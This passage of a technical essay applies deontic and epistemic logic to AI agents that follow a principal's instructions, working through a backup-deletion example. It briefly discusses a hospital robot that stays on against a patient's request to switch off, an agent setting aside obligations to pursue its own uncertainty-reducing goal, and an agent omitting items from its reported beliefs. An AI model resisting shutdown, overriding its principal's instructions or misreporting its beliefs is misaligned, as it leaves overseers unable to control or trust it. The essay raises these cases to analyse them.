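In the backup example, let the list for *w*₁ contain "delete A" and "keep B", and let the list for *w*₂ contain "delete B" and "keep A". This makes B(O*a* ∨ O*b*) true and BO(*a* ∨ *b*) false, as we wanted. It also makes BOφ false for every φ, because the two lists have nothing in common. Only the disjunction B(O*a* ∨ O*b*) expresses the agent's whole task, so a program that stores obligations one at a time has nothing to store. At *w*₃, where the principal left the choice open, the designer can list "delete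 A or B", which makes O(*a* ∨ *b*) true there. These results are correct, but only because the designer wrote them into the lists, and the semantics does not explain why a proposition belongs on a list.

### Ranking the agent's options

Cariani's resolution semantics does offer an explanation. It evaluates an obligation against three things that the context supplies: a set of mutually exclusive options, a ranking of them, and a benchmark that separates the permissible options from the impermissible ones. A statement *holds* at an option if choosing that option guarantees that it is true. Oφ is then true if and only if:

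- every option settles whether φ is true (Cariani calls such a φ "visible");
- φ holds at all the best options;
- every option at which φ holds is permissible.

Suppose Jenny can get to school by running, walking, swimming or driving. Running ranks highest, walking and swimming tie for second, and only driving falls below the benchmark. Jenny ought to run or walk, because running is best and walking is acceptable. It is false that she ought to run or drive, because driving is unacceptable. Ross's inference fails for the same reason, since burning the letter is impermissible. If every option is a single world and all of them are permissible, the clause reduces to the standard one.

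Simplification fails too, and Cariani counts this in the theory's favour. In Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's example, Professor Procrastinate is the best person to review a book but will almost certainly never write the review if he accepts. Declining would let someone less qualified but more reliable do it. Jackson and Pargetter hold that he ought to accept and write, but that "he ought to accept" is false. Cariani gets this result by ranking "accept without writing" below the benchmark, but the professor's unreliability plays no direct part in the calculation. If "accept without writing" is listed as an option for a perfectly diligent reviewer, it is also false that she ought to accept. To avoid this, we have to leave that option off the diligent reviewer's list.

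Whether O*a* is true therefore depends on which courses of action are on the list. By default, Cariani includes the coarsest ones that the agent's goals and values distinguish. People do this without thinking in conversation, but an agent's designer has to do it explicitly. If the list omits wiping the whole server, O*a* can be true and a careless planner may still wipe the server. Including that option makes O*a* false, and only something more specific, such as "delete A and keep B", is obligatory.

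The options for the backups are "delete A only", "delete B only" and "delete neither". Only the first is permissible at *w*₁ and only the second at *w*₂, so O*a* holds at *w*₁, O*b* holds at *w*₂, and O(*a* ∨ *b*) holds at neither. At *w*₃ both single deletions are permissible and equally good, so O(*a* ∨ *b*) is true. In standard deontic logic, the agent in doubt and the agent with a choice had the same beliefs about their obligations, but under the changed rules BO(*a* ∨ *b*) is true only for the agent with a choice. If BOφ is true, φ is a safe goal with respect to the listed options.

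However, this semantics handles prohibitions badly. At *w*₁ the agent must not delete B, but O¬*b* is false because "delete neither" is a way of keeping B and is impermissible. The same option makes O(*a* → *r*) false, so the agent can't store a policy of reporting deletions in that form. A designer who uses this semantics should record prohibitions by marking options as impermissible, not by writing O¬φ.

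Permission also needs its own definition. O(*a* ∨ *b*) is false at *w*₁, so under the usual definition of P as ¬O¬, the agent would be permitted to keep both backups even though it ought to delete A. Cariani accepts that "ought" and "may" can no longer be defined in terms of each other. Every repair that blocks Ross's inference has this consequence.

The theory also helps with some conditional instructions. On a widely held account, an "if" clause restricts the worlds that the "ought" ranges over. Combined with the standard rule for "ought", this makes "if you delete B, you ought to delete B" true in every situation, since you delete B in all the remaining worlds. In resolution semantics the sentence can be false, because deleting B stays below the benchmark.

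To handle conflicting orders, Cariani follows Bas van Fraassen in replacing the single ranking with several, so that φ is obligatory if it is obligatory on at least one of them. With one ranking per order, O*a* and O¬*a* can both be true without implying O(*a* ∧ ¬*a*).

### What exactly would fulfil a command

Truthmaker semantics keeps simplification and gives up replacement of equivalents. Fine, in *Compliance and Command III*, extends to conditional imperatives an approach that the first two parts of the work developed for unconditional commands and obligations. It starts from actions and their parts instead of whole worlds. An action *exactly complies* with a command if it fulfils the command and includes nothing irrelevant to doing so. Deleting A exactly complies with "delete A", while deleting A and emptying the recycle bin does not. For compound commands:

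- An action exactly complies with φ ∧ ψ if it combines an action that exactly complies with φ and one that exactly complies with ψ.
- An action exactly complies with φ ∨ ψ if it exactly complies with φ or exactly complies with ψ.

One command *contains* another if every way of complying with the first includes a way of complying with the second, and every way of complying with the second is part of some way of complying with the first. We can get a clause for obligation by treating everything the norms demand at *w* as one large command, and counting Oφ as true at *w* if that command contains φ.

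"Delete A and report it" contains "delete A", because the only way to comply with it includes deleting A. "Delete A" does not contain "delete A or B", because deleting B complies with the second command but is not part of any way of complying with the first. The limit proof fails at line 1 because *a* and *a* ∧ (*a* ∨ *b*) express different commands, even though they are true at the same worlds. Deleting A exactly complies with both, but deleting A and B together exactly complies only with *a* ∧ (*a* ∨ *b*).

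The overall command at *w*₁ is "delete A and keep B", and at *w*₂ it is "delete B and keep A". Neither contains "delete A or B", so BO(*a* ∨ *b*) is false for the agent in doubt. At *w*₃ the overall command is "delete A and keep B, or delete B and keep A", which contains "delete A or B". Prohibitions still follow, since "delete A and keep B" contains "keep B".

The loss of replacement causes practical problems because programs routinely rewrite formulas into a standard form before storing or comparing them, and a rewrite that is harmless in ordinary logic can here change what the agent ought to do. The designer also has to specify which actions are parts of which. If unlocking a disk is not part of deleting its contents, an agent that ought to delete the contents can't infer that it ought to unlock the disk. Since simplification holds, an obligation whose content is "restore the files and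 someone wrongly deleted them" still implies that someone ought to have deleted them, so the designer must keep the wrongful deletion outside the scope of O.

Fine adds conditional commands because people often want what they prescribe to depend on how things are or on what else the agent has done. This reason applies directly to instructions for AI agents, such as "If you delete a backup, report it."

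### Obligations to act

O*a* requires only that the agent delete A, and it leaves open whether the agent itself brings about a result. This matters for instructions such as "make sure that A is gone". If *a* meant "A is gone" instead, a nightly clean-up job could make *a* true while the agent did nothing.

McNamara (2004), in *Agential obligation as non-agential personal obligation plus agency*, builds a logic around this difference. He uses an example from Christen Krogh and Henning Herrestad in which a manager has an obligation that the board receive the company's financial statement every month, and an assistant sends it without being asked. The obligation is the manager's, but the assistant has fulfilled it. McNamara therefore reads O as an obligation *to be such that* something is the case and adds a second operator, E, for agency, where Eφ means "the agent brings it about that φ". OEφ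 is then an obligation that only the agent can fulfil.

E has a neighbourhood clause: Eφ is true at *w* if and only if the set of φ-worlds is on the list of what the agent brings about at *w*. McNamara puts four conditions on the list:

- Whatever the agent brings about is true.
- The agent never brings about a logical truth.
- An agent that brings about each of two things brings about both together.
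- An agent that brings about a conjunction brings about at least one of its parts.

The list is not closed under consequence, so E*a* does not imply E(*a* ∨ *b*), and OE*a* does not imply OE(*a* ∨ *b*). O can remain a normal operator, so the agent can still combine an instruction with a policy. An agent that ought to bring about its own knowledge of an intruder is also no longer obliged to bring about an intrusion.

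E(*a* ∧ *b*) does not imply E*a*, because if someone else has already removed backup A, the agent brings it about that both backups are gone by removing B. A principal who wants the agent to remove each backup itself means O(E*a* ∧ E*b*), which implies OE*a*.

This repair is easy to undo by accident. O is still normal and E*a* implies *a*, so OE*a* still implies O*a*, O(*a* ∨ *b*) and O(E*a* ∨ E*b*). For the agent in doubt, BOE(*a* ∨ *b*) no longer follows, but BO(E*a* ∨ E*b*) does. The repair protects an agent only if its planner accepts only formulas that begin with OE. Even then, part of Ross's inference still holds inside E. Since *a* is equivalent to (*a* ∨ *b*) ∧ (*a* ∨ ¬*b*), McNamara's condition on conjunctions implies that an agent that brings about *a* also brings about *a* ∨ *b* or *a* ∨ ¬*b*.

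### Keeping norms outside the logic

All these repairs treat an obligation as a formula that is true or false at a world. David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre's input/output logic (2000) instead treats a norm as a rule, written as a pair (*c*, *x*) and read "given *c*, it is obligatory that *x*". The agent's beliefs are the input, and its obligations are the output. Deriving *x* from the rule (*c*, *x*) and the fact *c* is called *detachment*.

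The bridge from commands to obligations becomes a set of such rules. With the principal's authority taken for granted, and *a* and *b* again standing for the agent's deletions, the backup example needs four:

- (C*a*, *a*): if the principal commanded the deletion of A, delete A.
- (C*b*, *b*): if the principal commanded the deletion of B, delete B.
- (C*a*, *r*) and (C*b*, *r*): in either case, report what you deleted.

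If the agent believes C*a*, it detaches *a* and *r*. What it can detach from C*a* ∨ C*b* depends on which of the following derivation rules the designer adopts:

- **Strengthening the input.** A norm for *c* also applies to any input that implies *c*.
- **Weakening the output.** If *c* makes *x* obligatory, it makes everything that *x* implies obligatory. This is inheritance.
- **Replacement.** If *c* makes *x* obligatory, it makes everything equivalent to *x* obligatory.
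- **Joining inputs.** If *c* makes *x* obligatory and *d* makes *x* obligatory, then *c* ∨ *d* does too.

| Derivation rules | Output for C*a* | Output for C*a* ∨ C*b* |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening, weakening | *a*, *r*, *a* ∨ *b* | nothing |
| Strengthening, weakening, joining | *a*, *r*, *a* ∨ *b* | *r*, *a* ∨ *b* |
| Strengthening, replacement, joining | *a*, *r* | *r* |

(The table leaves out other weaker consequences and equivalents.) The middle row reproduces the problem, because weakening turns both *a* and *b* into *a* ∨ *b*, and joining then derives *a* ∨ *b* from the doubt. The last row uses one of the systems that Farjami defines and gives the most useful result for an agent in doubt. It yields the duty to report, which both readings share, and does not yield "delete A or B". But this system again gives up simplification. From a single norm (C*a*, *a* ∧ *r*), the agent could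 detach neither *a* nor *r* separately, so the designer has to write one norm for each thing required.

Rules also avoid the problem with ordinary conditionals, which are true whenever their "if" part is false. A norm whose condition is not met produces no output. Since the input is facts and the output is obligations, a program can compare the two. *Reasoning in Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty* (Besold, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with regulations for holiday cottages. If the input includes a dog and the output is that there should be no dog, someone has broken a rule. A further rule can then require a fence because there is a dog.

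#### Farjami's version for AI alignment

Farjami applies input/output logic to AI systems that are uncertain about values and norms. His main change is to apply the Up operator, which never combines statements, to both the inputs and the outputs. In his example, a hospital robot called RoboNurse has two norms. It should switch off if a patient asks it to, but it should not switch off if doing so would endanger the patient. Both norms apply when a half-coherent patient in danger asks it to switch off. In the original system, the two outputs combine into a contradiction, from which every statement follows. In Farjami's system, RoboNurse has only the two conflicting outputs.

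To choose between them, Farjami adds a ranking of scenarios. An output counts as an obligation only if it also holds in the best scenarios in which its condition is met. RoboNurse must stay on if the ranking puts safety first, and must switch off if the ranking puts the patient's autonomy first. The ranking therefore settles the moral questions, including whether a machine may resist someone who is trying to turn it off. Farjami acknowledges that the framework provides no way to reason about the ranking or revise it. He describes the paper as groundwork for later experiments. It contains proofs and a theorem-prover implementation but no trial with a working AI system.

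Keeping the inputs apart is also riskier than Farjami's discussion suggests. He gives three norms, in which *a* calls for *x*, *b* calls for *x*, and *a* and *b* together call for ¬*x*. With *a* and *b* as separate inputs, his system outputs only *x*, which he presents as the absence of a conflict. Keeping inputs separate makes some sense if they are the opinions of different people, but factual inputs need to be combined before the rules apply to them. If the norms are "delete old backups", "delete large backups" and "keep any backup that is both old and large", an agent that learns separately that a backup is old and that it is large never applies the exception and deletes the backup.

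### The formal trouble with free choice

Some repairs go further and turn the free choice inference into a law for permission, P(φ ∨ ψ) → (Pφ ∧ Pψ). Adding it to a logic with replacement of equivalents has an absurd result, because φ is equivalent to (φ ∧ ψ) ∨ (φ ∧ ¬ψ):

1. ⊢ Pφ → P((φ ∧ ψ) ∨ (φ ∧ ¬ψ)) (replacement of equivalents)
2. ⊢ P((φ ∧ ψ) ∨ (φ ∧ ¬ψ)) → P(φ ∧ ψ) (free choice)
3. ⊢ Pφ → P(φ ∧ ψ) (lines 1 and 2)

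Permission to delete A becomes permission to delete A and B, or to delete A and wipe the server. The problem is worse in standard deontic logic, where Pφ also implies P(φ ∨ ψ). Free choice then gives Pψ for any ψ, so a single permission permits everything.

In an abstract in *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (2023), edited by Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues, Huimin Dong describes the step in line 3 for acts and notes that it becomes a paradox once the second act is forbidden. On the "open reading" of permission in dynamic logic, an act is permitted when every way of doing it is acceptable. Dong proposes to resolve the paradox by adding a notion of normality to this reading. The idea is promising for agents because a principal who permits a deletion presumably has the normal ways of deleting in mind, but a designer would have to specify which ways are normal.

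Truthmaker semantics blocks line 1. Deleting both backups exactly complies with "delete A and B, or delete A and keep B" but not with "delete A", so the two instructions are not interchangeable. Resolution semantics allows Pφ to mean that every listed option at which φ holds is permissible. Free choice and replacement then both hold, and line 3 is harmless because such permissions rarely hold. If "delete both" is a listed option and the agent must not choose it, then "you may delete A" is already false. For most systems, writing out the two permissions is easier.

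### Choosing a repair

As the limit proof implies, no row in the table below has "no" in the first column and an unqualified "yes" in the other two. For the agency operator, the columns concern obligations of the form OEφ. For input/output logic, they concern the outputs.

| Approach | Does "delete A" yield "delete A or B"? | Does "delete A and report" yield "delete A"? | Are equivalents interchangeable? |
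|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deontic logic | yes | yes | yes |
| Neighbourhood semantics | no | no | yes |
| Resolution semantics | no, if deleting B is a listed, impermissible option | only if every listed way of deleting A is permissible | yes |
| Truthmaker semantics | no | yes | no |
| Agency operator | no | no | yes |
| Input/output logic with weakening | yes | yes | yes |
| Input/output logic without weakening | no | no | yes |

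Input/output logic best suits standing policies and conditional instructions, such as "report any backup you delete", because a rule has no effect until its condition is met, and the designer can add or remove it without changing the others. The logic lacks simplification, the inference from an obligation to do A and B to an obligation to do A, but this hardly matters if each rule requires only one thing.

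Truthmaker semantics suits an order with several parts, such as "archive A, delete it and report", provided that the program stores commands as the principal gave them. Resolution semantics suits an open choice among a short, known list of actions, where it can identify which disjunctions are safe for the planner to pursue. It works poorly for a long list of prohibitions. When it matters who acts, only the agency operator distinguishes "check this yourself" from "make sure that someone has checked it". A neighbourhood list can hold contradictory orders together until the principal resolves them.

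An agent that tests each act against all its obligations at every world it considers possible gains nothing from blocking Ross's inference. It can use standard deontic logic unchanged, keeping its simple proofs and full power to combine instructions. The other approaches are worth their drawbacks when some component, such as a planner, receives obligations one at a time.

For an ambiguous order like "Delete the old backup", no choice of rules for O can determine which backup the principal meant. The program should store the order as the disjunction C*a* ∨ C*b* and use input/output logic without weakening to find the duties that both readings share. It should wait to delete either backup until it can settle or weigh the two readings.

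## Changing the rules for belief

Suppose the principal gives the agent a sixty-page data policy before asking it to delete anything. Page 3 requires the agent to keep all records under legal hold. Page 41 places the records of every open court case under legal hold, and an annex lists the open cases. Backup A contains records from one of those cases. Together these facts imply O¬*a*, the obligation not to delete A. Under the standard rules, if the agent believes each of these facts, it already believes O¬*a*, along with every other obligation the document implies, however long it would take to work them out.

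This problem is called logical omniscience. Logicians often describe it as closure under implication, but *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) treats it as a wider problem, because knowledge in these logics is also closed under conjunction and logical equivalence, among other things. According to the paper, a solution has to balance the degree of idealisation against the agents' logical abilities.

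### When the idealisation is fair

Davis and Morgenstern, in *Epistemic Logic and its Applications*, describe two settings in which closure is natural. One is a knowledge base that "knows" whatever follows from the sentences stored in it. The other is a device that "knows" whatever is true whenever the device is in its current state. By this definition, a thermometer reading 20 degrees knows that the room is warmer than 10 degrees. It also knows that four colours are enough for any map, since that is always true. This is odd but harmless, because the definition concerns the information the state carries, not anything the thermometer works out.

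A designer can read B in the same way. To find out what the policy requires of the agent, given the facts it has, the designer needs all the consequences, including those the agent would never reach. Omniscience also does little harm when the problem is small. With two backups and four rules, a program can work out everything relevant instantly.

The idealisation misdescribes the agent when someone uses it to predict or explain behaviour. Even in propositional logic, as Davis and Morgenstern note, testing whether a conclusion follows is co-NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast for every set of premises. Suppose the agent never connects page 41 with the annex and deletes A. According to the standard logic, it believed that it ought to keep A and deleted it anyway. An investigator who relied on the logic would report disobedience when the agent had only overlooked the connection.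 A safety proof can fail for the same reason, since "Whenever BO¬*a* holds, the agent keeps A" may be true of an ideal reasoner but false of the program the principal is running.

### Three weaker kinds of belief

Let Xφ mean "the agent explicitly believes φ", and keep B for the standard operator. The main repairs give X different truth clauses.

| Approach | Xφ is true at *w* if and only if | XO*a* does not give XO(*a* ∨ *b*) if |
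|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Bφ is true at *w*, and φ is on the list of statements the agent is aware of at *w* | O(*a* ∨ *b*) is not on the list |
| Impossible worlds | φ is true at every world the agent considers possible, some of which may break the laws of logic | O*a* is true at all these worlds and O(*a* ∨ *b*) is false at one of them |
| Limited reasoning | The agent can derive φ from its starting beliefs with its own rules and the steps it has available | No rule leads to O(*a* ∨ *b*), or the steps run out |

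#### Awareness

Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern introduced awareness logic in 1988. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* reviews their definition, in which explicit knowledge is implicit knowledge plus awareness. The same definition works for belief. The agent with the policy implicitly believes O¬*a*, but believes it explicitly only if that formula is on its awareness list.

The result then depends on how the designer draws up the list. According to *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, a survey by Halpern and Riccardo Pucella, economists typically assume that an agent is aware of a statement exactly when it is aware of all the basic statements in it. This suits an agent that has never heard of backup B and so has no beliefs about it, but the agent in the running example knows about both backups. It is aware of *a* and of *b*, and therefore of O(*a* ∨ *b*), so XO*a* still gives XO(*a*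 ∨ *b*). To block this step, the designer has to list whole formulas, such as those the agent has considered, and explain why O(*a* ∨ *b*) is not among them.

Considering a formula may not be enough for explicit belief either. The agent may have asked itself whether it ought to keep A, and have all the premises it needs to answer, without having inferred the answer. The logic in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025) allows for this, since it requires more for explicit knowledge than implicit knowledge and awareness.

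*Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases* (2018) takes a closely related approach, in which an agent explicitly believes the formulas in its belief base. Explicit belief is not closed under conjunction or logical equivalence. The clauses in the policy's text could serve as the belief base. An agent that had stored only "delete A and report it" would then not explicitly believe "report it and delete A". This is a serious drawback, because the two instructions differ only in word order.

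Awareness logic can only remove beliefs from those that KD45 gives the agent. In KD45 the agent must consider at least one world possible, and everything it explicitly believes is true at that world. Awareness logic therefore cannot describe an agent that has accepted two contradictory clauses of a long policy without noticing the contradiction, and long policies often contain such clauses.

#### Impossible worlds

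We can represent this agent with impossible worlds. Each impossible world has a list of formulas, and a formula is true there exactly when it is on the list, even if this breaks the laws of logic. If every world the agent considers possible is of this kind and lists both O*a* and O¬*a*, the agent believes both. To block Ross's inference, we take an agent that is certain the principal means A and add an impossible world *u* whose list contains O*a* but not O(*a* ∨ *b*). The agent considers *w*₁ and *u* possible, so XO*a* is true and XO(*a* ∨ *b*) is false.

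Halpern and Pucella recommend impossible worlds for cases like that of Alice, who does not know whether some large number is prime. Alice takes both answers seriously, but one of them is logically false and so isn't true in any ordinary world. An agent that wonders whether its policy forbids deleting A is in the same position. The policy's clauses and the facts already determine the answer, but representing the agent's doubt still requires a "yes" world and a "no" world. Awareness logic would instead describe the agent from the outside, as not having noticed the right answer, which holds at every world.

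The method's weakness is that it can describe any state of mind, and there is seldom a principled way to choose the worlds. Only the designer's decision kept O(*a* ∨ *b*) off the list for *u*.

#### Limited reasoning

It is more informative to say how the agent reasons. Halpern and Pucella describe an approach by Kurt Konolige (1986), on which an agent believes whatever it can derive from an initial set of formulas with rules that are sound but may be incomplete. Suppose the agent has just two rules for obligations:

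- From O(φ ∧ ψ), infer Oφ and Oψ.
- From Oφ and O(φ → ψ), infer Oψ.

Given O*a* and O(*a* → *r*), the agent concludes that it ought to report the deletion, O*r*. It never reaches O(*a* ∨ *b*), because neither rule introduces an "or". It therefore keeps the inferences it needs for its work while avoiding the troublesome one, and most repairs to O cannot do both.

A designer can also count reasoning steps. The agent's beliefs at step 0 are the clauses of the policy, and each later step adds whatever follows from one use of a rule. The number of steps available before a deadline then determines what the agent believes when it has to act. This is realistic, and it shows the danger that an agent will act too early. For example, an agent may need one step to find the clause requiring it to delete old backups and five more to find the legal hold, so it deletes A if it acts after three steps.

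"Algorithmic knowledge" generalises the idea by allowing any program to be used to determine what the agent knows. Given φ, the program returns "yes", "no" or "?", and the agent knows φ if the output is "yes". If the program is sound, "no" means that φ is false at some world the agent considers possible, while "?" guarantees nothing. If the agent runs out of time while checking whether the policy forbids deleting A, the program returns "?". Treating that as "no" repeats the mistake of inferring permission from not knowing of a prohibition. The agent should delete A only after it has derived that doing so is permitted.

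An explicit program is useful only if the designer can write one down. Halpern and Pucella suggest using awareness when only the result matters, such as whether an eavesdropper has decrypted a message by some unknown method. Similarly, a designer who cannot describe how the agent's software draws its conclusions may have to just list those conclusions.

#### The obligation remains

All three approaches can stop the agent from *believing* O(*a* ∨ *b*), but they do not block Ross's inference for O, so the formula remains true. A separate component that computes obligations from the policy will still derive it and can pass it to a planner.

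Blocking the inference in B also makes safety depend on the agent's limitations, because the belief returns if an upgrade gives the agent more time, a longer awareness list or a rule for "or". If a conclusion would be harmful even when a perfect reasoner drew it, the fault is in the theory of obligation or in how the program uses its conclusions, and weakening the reasoner only hides that fault. Weakening B is the right response when the conclusion is correct but the agent hasn't reached it, as with the legal hold. Engesser and Ciabattoni weaken the logic of obligation but keep KD45 for belief.

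### Belief as high probability

An agent may also lack full belief because its evidence is imperfect. A simple way to represent this is to let Bφ mean that the probability of φ, given the agent's evidence, is at least some threshold, such as 0.9.

If an agent reads each of 20 instructions correctly with independent probability 0.95, it believes each reading but not their conjunction, whose probability is about 0.36. It also doesn't believe that at least one reading is wrong, because the probability of that is only about 0.64. With 45 instructions, that probability passes 0.9, and the agent believes each reading while also believing that at least one is wrong, like the author in the preface paradox.

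Aggregation for B therefore fails, but the other closure principles still hold. A statement is at least as probable as anything that implies it, so inheritance holds. Logical truths have probability 1, and a statement and its negation cannot both reach 0.9. Because inheritance holds, the threshold does not block Ross's inference. If O*a* has probability 0.95, O(*a* ∨ *b*) has at least that probability.

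Axiom K for belief fails along with aggregation. If O*a* and O(*a* → *r*) each have probability 0.9, the probability of O*r* may be as low as 0.8. An agent that treats every premise above the threshold as certain will overestimate the probability of its conclusions, and the error grows with every premise. It is better to keep the probabilities throughout the reasoning and apply the threshold only to the conclusion.

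Independence matters a great deal here. If the agent's mistakes have a common cause, such as having opened the wrong project, it may have read all 20 instructions correctly with probability 0.95 or all of them wrongly with probability 0.05. It can then believe the conjunction too. An agent that reports "I did everything you asked" needs to know which situation it is in. (Whether 0.95 is enough to act on depends on what a mistake would cost, which no fixed threshold takes into account.)

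The choice among the weaker kinds of belief also affects probability. Halpern and Pucella show that the ordinary laws of probability still hold with awareness, so logically equivalent statements always have the same probability. If the policy implies O¬*a* and the agent is certain of every clause, O¬*a* has probability 1, even if the agent has never thought about it. With impossible worlds, the agent can give O¬*a* a probability of one half while it is still reading. But then the probabilities of a statement and its negation need not add up to 1, and the designer has to impose any such law that the agent should obey.

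### Logics that contain probabilities

A threshold uses probabilities to determine beliefs and then discards the probabilities. *Probabilistic Deontic Logics for Reasoning about Uncertain Norms* (de Wit, Doder and Meyer, 2023) instead includes the probabilities in its formulas. The operator *w* gives the probability of a statement, so *w*(O*q*) ≥ 0.9 means there is at least a 0.9 probability that one ought to be quiet. A model consists of a set of states with a probability measure, and each state has its own deontic model. In the paper's library example, four states have probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. People ought to be quiet in the first three, so *w*(O*q*) is 0.9.

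The agent in doubt about the backups can now record that it leans towards A, with *w*(O*a*) = 0.7 and *w*(O*b*) = 0.3. Plain B treats this agent like one that has no preference between the readings. However, O is still a normal operator, so O(*a* ∨ *b*) holds in every state and has probability 1, which makes it more probable than either of the obligations it was derived from. A program that ranked its obligations by probability and worked on the most certain one would choose "delete A or B" over "delete A". de Wit and colleagues count an obligation that holds in every state as undisputed knowledge, so O(*a* ∨ *b*) gets that status even though it is the formula least suitable as a goal.

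The first logic does not allow plain statements about obligation and statements about probability in the same formula. A rule such as "if the probability of O*a* is below 0.9, the agent ought to ask" combines the two, so it needs the second logic. The second logic also covers several agents and can assign probabilities to statements about probability. For example, it can express that agent *i* is at least 90 percent sure that agent *j* gives O*q* a probability of at most 0.2. An agent could use this to represent its suspicion that its principal is also unsure what the retention policy requires. Neither logic can place a probability inside O, as "you ought to be 90 percent sure before you delete anything" would require.

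Both logics are decidable, meaning a program can always determine whether a formula is satisfiable. For the first logic, this takes at most polynomial memory, which is no worse than for deontic logic without probabilities. De Wit and colleagues acknowledge that standard deontic logic is a questionable base, especially for rules about what to do after a violation, but say another deontic logic could replace it. They leave conditional probabilities to later work.

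A single probability also can't distinguish balanced evidence from no evidence. The agent may give O*a* a probability of one half because the principal has used "the old backup" equally often for A and for B, or because the agent has never seen the phrase before. Subjective logic separates these cases by using three numbers that add up to 1, for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Balanced evidence gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), and no evidence gives (0, 0, 1).

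*NAEL* (Lerma and Peñaloza, 2025) proposes an architecture for ethical agents that uses subjective logic alongside a simple deontic logic. It has separate modules for obligations, degrees of belief, and other agents' perspectives. Each module reasons by itself, because a tighter combination might be undecidable, and passes its results to the others, possibly losing some information. In the paper's example, an agent divides scarce water among two communities and a wildlife sanctuary, and may give a community lower priority if the data about it is very uncertain.

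That rule would work badly for an agent following instructions. An agent that is unsure what its principal wants has a reason to find out, and the instruction is no less important. The agent in Lerma and Peñaloza's proposal may also set aside short-term obligations to reduce "free energy", a measure of uncertainty, across all the agents and their environment, and few principals would intend this. The triples are the useful part of the proposal for the backup problem, and a designer could adopt them alone. The water example illustrates the design but does not test it.

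### Agents that trust their own conclusions

An agent that has read 20 instructions with 95 percent reliability should suspect that some of its beliefs about its obligations are wrong. In KD45, it cannot suspect this of any particular belief, because B(BOφ → Oφ) is a theorem. This means the agent believes that if it believes it ought to do something, then it ought to do it. If BOφ is true, the agent believes Oφ, which implies the conditional, so by inheritance it believes the conditional too. If BOφ is false, the agent believes ¬BOφ by axiom 5, and since ¬BOφ also implies the conditional, the agent again believes it by inheritance.

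This overconfidence becomes a contradiction if the agent can form sentences about its own belief in those very sentences. Let *s* be the sentence "if the agent believes this sentence, it ought to delete B". Then:

1. ⊢ *s* ↔ (B*s* → O*b*) (what *s* means)
2. ⊢ B*s* → (BB*s* → BO*b*) (line 1, inheritance and axiom K for B)
3. ⊢ B*s* → BB*s* (axiom 4)
4. ⊢ B*s* → BO*b* (lines 2 and 3)
5. ⊢ B(B*s* → BO*b*) (line 4, necessitation)
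6. ⊢ B(BO*b* → O*b*) (KD45)
7. ⊢ B(B*s* → O*b*) (lines 5 and 6)
8. ⊢ B*s* (lines 1 and 7)
9. ⊢ BO*b* (lines 4 and 8)

The agent believes that it ought to delete B, although nobody has mentioned B. The same steps work for any formula in place of O*b*, so the agent also believes that it ought to keep B, and the two beliefs together contradict axiom D. Apart from line 6, the argument is the proof of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. In terms of belief, Löb's principle is B(Bφ → φ) → Bφ, which means that an agent that believes "if I believe φ, then φ is true" already believes φ.

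Löb's principle was originally about proof. If an agent believes exactly what it can prove in a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic, such sentences are unavoidable and the principle holds. The agent then cannot prove "if I can prove that I ought to delete A, then I ought to delete A" unless it can already prove that it ought to delete A. So it cannot prove in general that its own proofs about its obligations are correct. This becomes a practical problem when the agent delegates work to a copy of itself, because it cannot prove in advance that whatever the copy proves obligatory will actually be obligatory.

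Seth Ahrenbach's *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* argues that a logic for human-like agents must be able to express such sentences, and so has to give up an axiom. Ahrenbach proposes two logics of knowledge and belief that drop the introspection axioms, 4 and 5. Both keep axiom K, necessitation, and the principles that beliefs are consistent, that knowledge is true and that knowledge implies belief. In place of 4 and 5, the first logic adds the condition that if an agent believes φ, it does not believe that it fails to know φ. The second logic uses a weaker condition, requiring only that the agent not know that it fails to know φ.

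Without axiom 5, an agent that does not believe O*a* may not believe that it lacks this belief, so it may not realise that it ought to ask. A designer can work around this by adding a separate component that checks the agent's stored beliefs and sends the question if it finds neither O*a* nor O*b*.

A more serious problem is that the two logics are still inconsistent if they can express a sentence *k* that means "the agent does not know *k*". If the agent knew *k*, then *k* would be true, because whatever is known is true, and so the agent would not know it. Hence the agent does not know *k*. But that is what *k* means, so we have proved *k*, and by necessitation the agent knows it, which is a contradiction. David Kaplan and Richard Montague published this paradox in 1960. It uses neither introspection axiom, so dropping them does not prevent it. Ahrenbach proves that Löb's theorem is not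 derivable in the new logics, which is a weaker result than proving them consistent in a language that can express *k*.

This argument does not apply to the belief part of these logics, because beliefs need not be true. A designer who needs self-reference could use B alone, with only axioms K and D and necessitation. Most designers can avoid the problem by keeping to the simple language of B and O. They still have to check the translation into that language, since anyone can write "if you believe this sentence, you ought to delete B" in an ordinary message.

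### What the agent would list

None of these logics specifies how to find out what a given machine believes. Alexander's *Short-circuiting the definition of mathematical knowledge for an Artificial General Intelligence* proposes a behavioural test for knowledge, a related notion. Under this test, a machine knows a sentence if and only if it would eventually include that sentence in its answer to the command "Enumerate all the EA-sentences which you know". EA is Epistemic Arithmetic, the language of ordinary arithmetic with an added operator for knowledge.

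Alexander argues that the definition is not circular, even though "know" appears in the command, because the machine's answer depends on how it already understands the English word, not on anyone's definition. Similarly, Bob could define "blurple" as the colour of whichever card Alice picks when he tells her to choose the blurple one. Alice does not know the definition, so her choice cannot depend on it.

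Closure then means that if the machine would list φ and φ → ψ, it would also list ψ. This can be true of an ideal machine with unlimited time even if it takes a million years to reach ψ. Alexander rejects the simpler test of asking the machine "Do you know φ?" A machine that answers every such question, and never claims to know a falsehood, must deny knowing either some axiom of arithmetic or some consequence of two things it says it knows. Otherwise its answers could be used to determine, for every program, whether it ever stops. This is the halting problem, which no machine can solve.

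The rejected test is more useful for an agent about to delete a backup, because it concerns what the agent can tell the principal now. An obligation that the agent would list only next year would come too late to protect the backup. Epistemic Arithmetic contains no "ought", but the command could easily be changed to "List the obligations you believe you have." An agent with full closure would never finish, because Ross's inference keeps adding to the list. An agent with only a few rules would give a short list that the principal could check.

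Alexander assumes a deterministic machine that never tires and always obeys. His proof that the list matches what the machine takes itself to know depends on this obedience. If an agent misunderstands the command or has a reason to leave an item out, its list is only evidence of what it believes, and the principal has to compare the list with what the agent does.

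## Recording new instructions, clarifications and withdrawals

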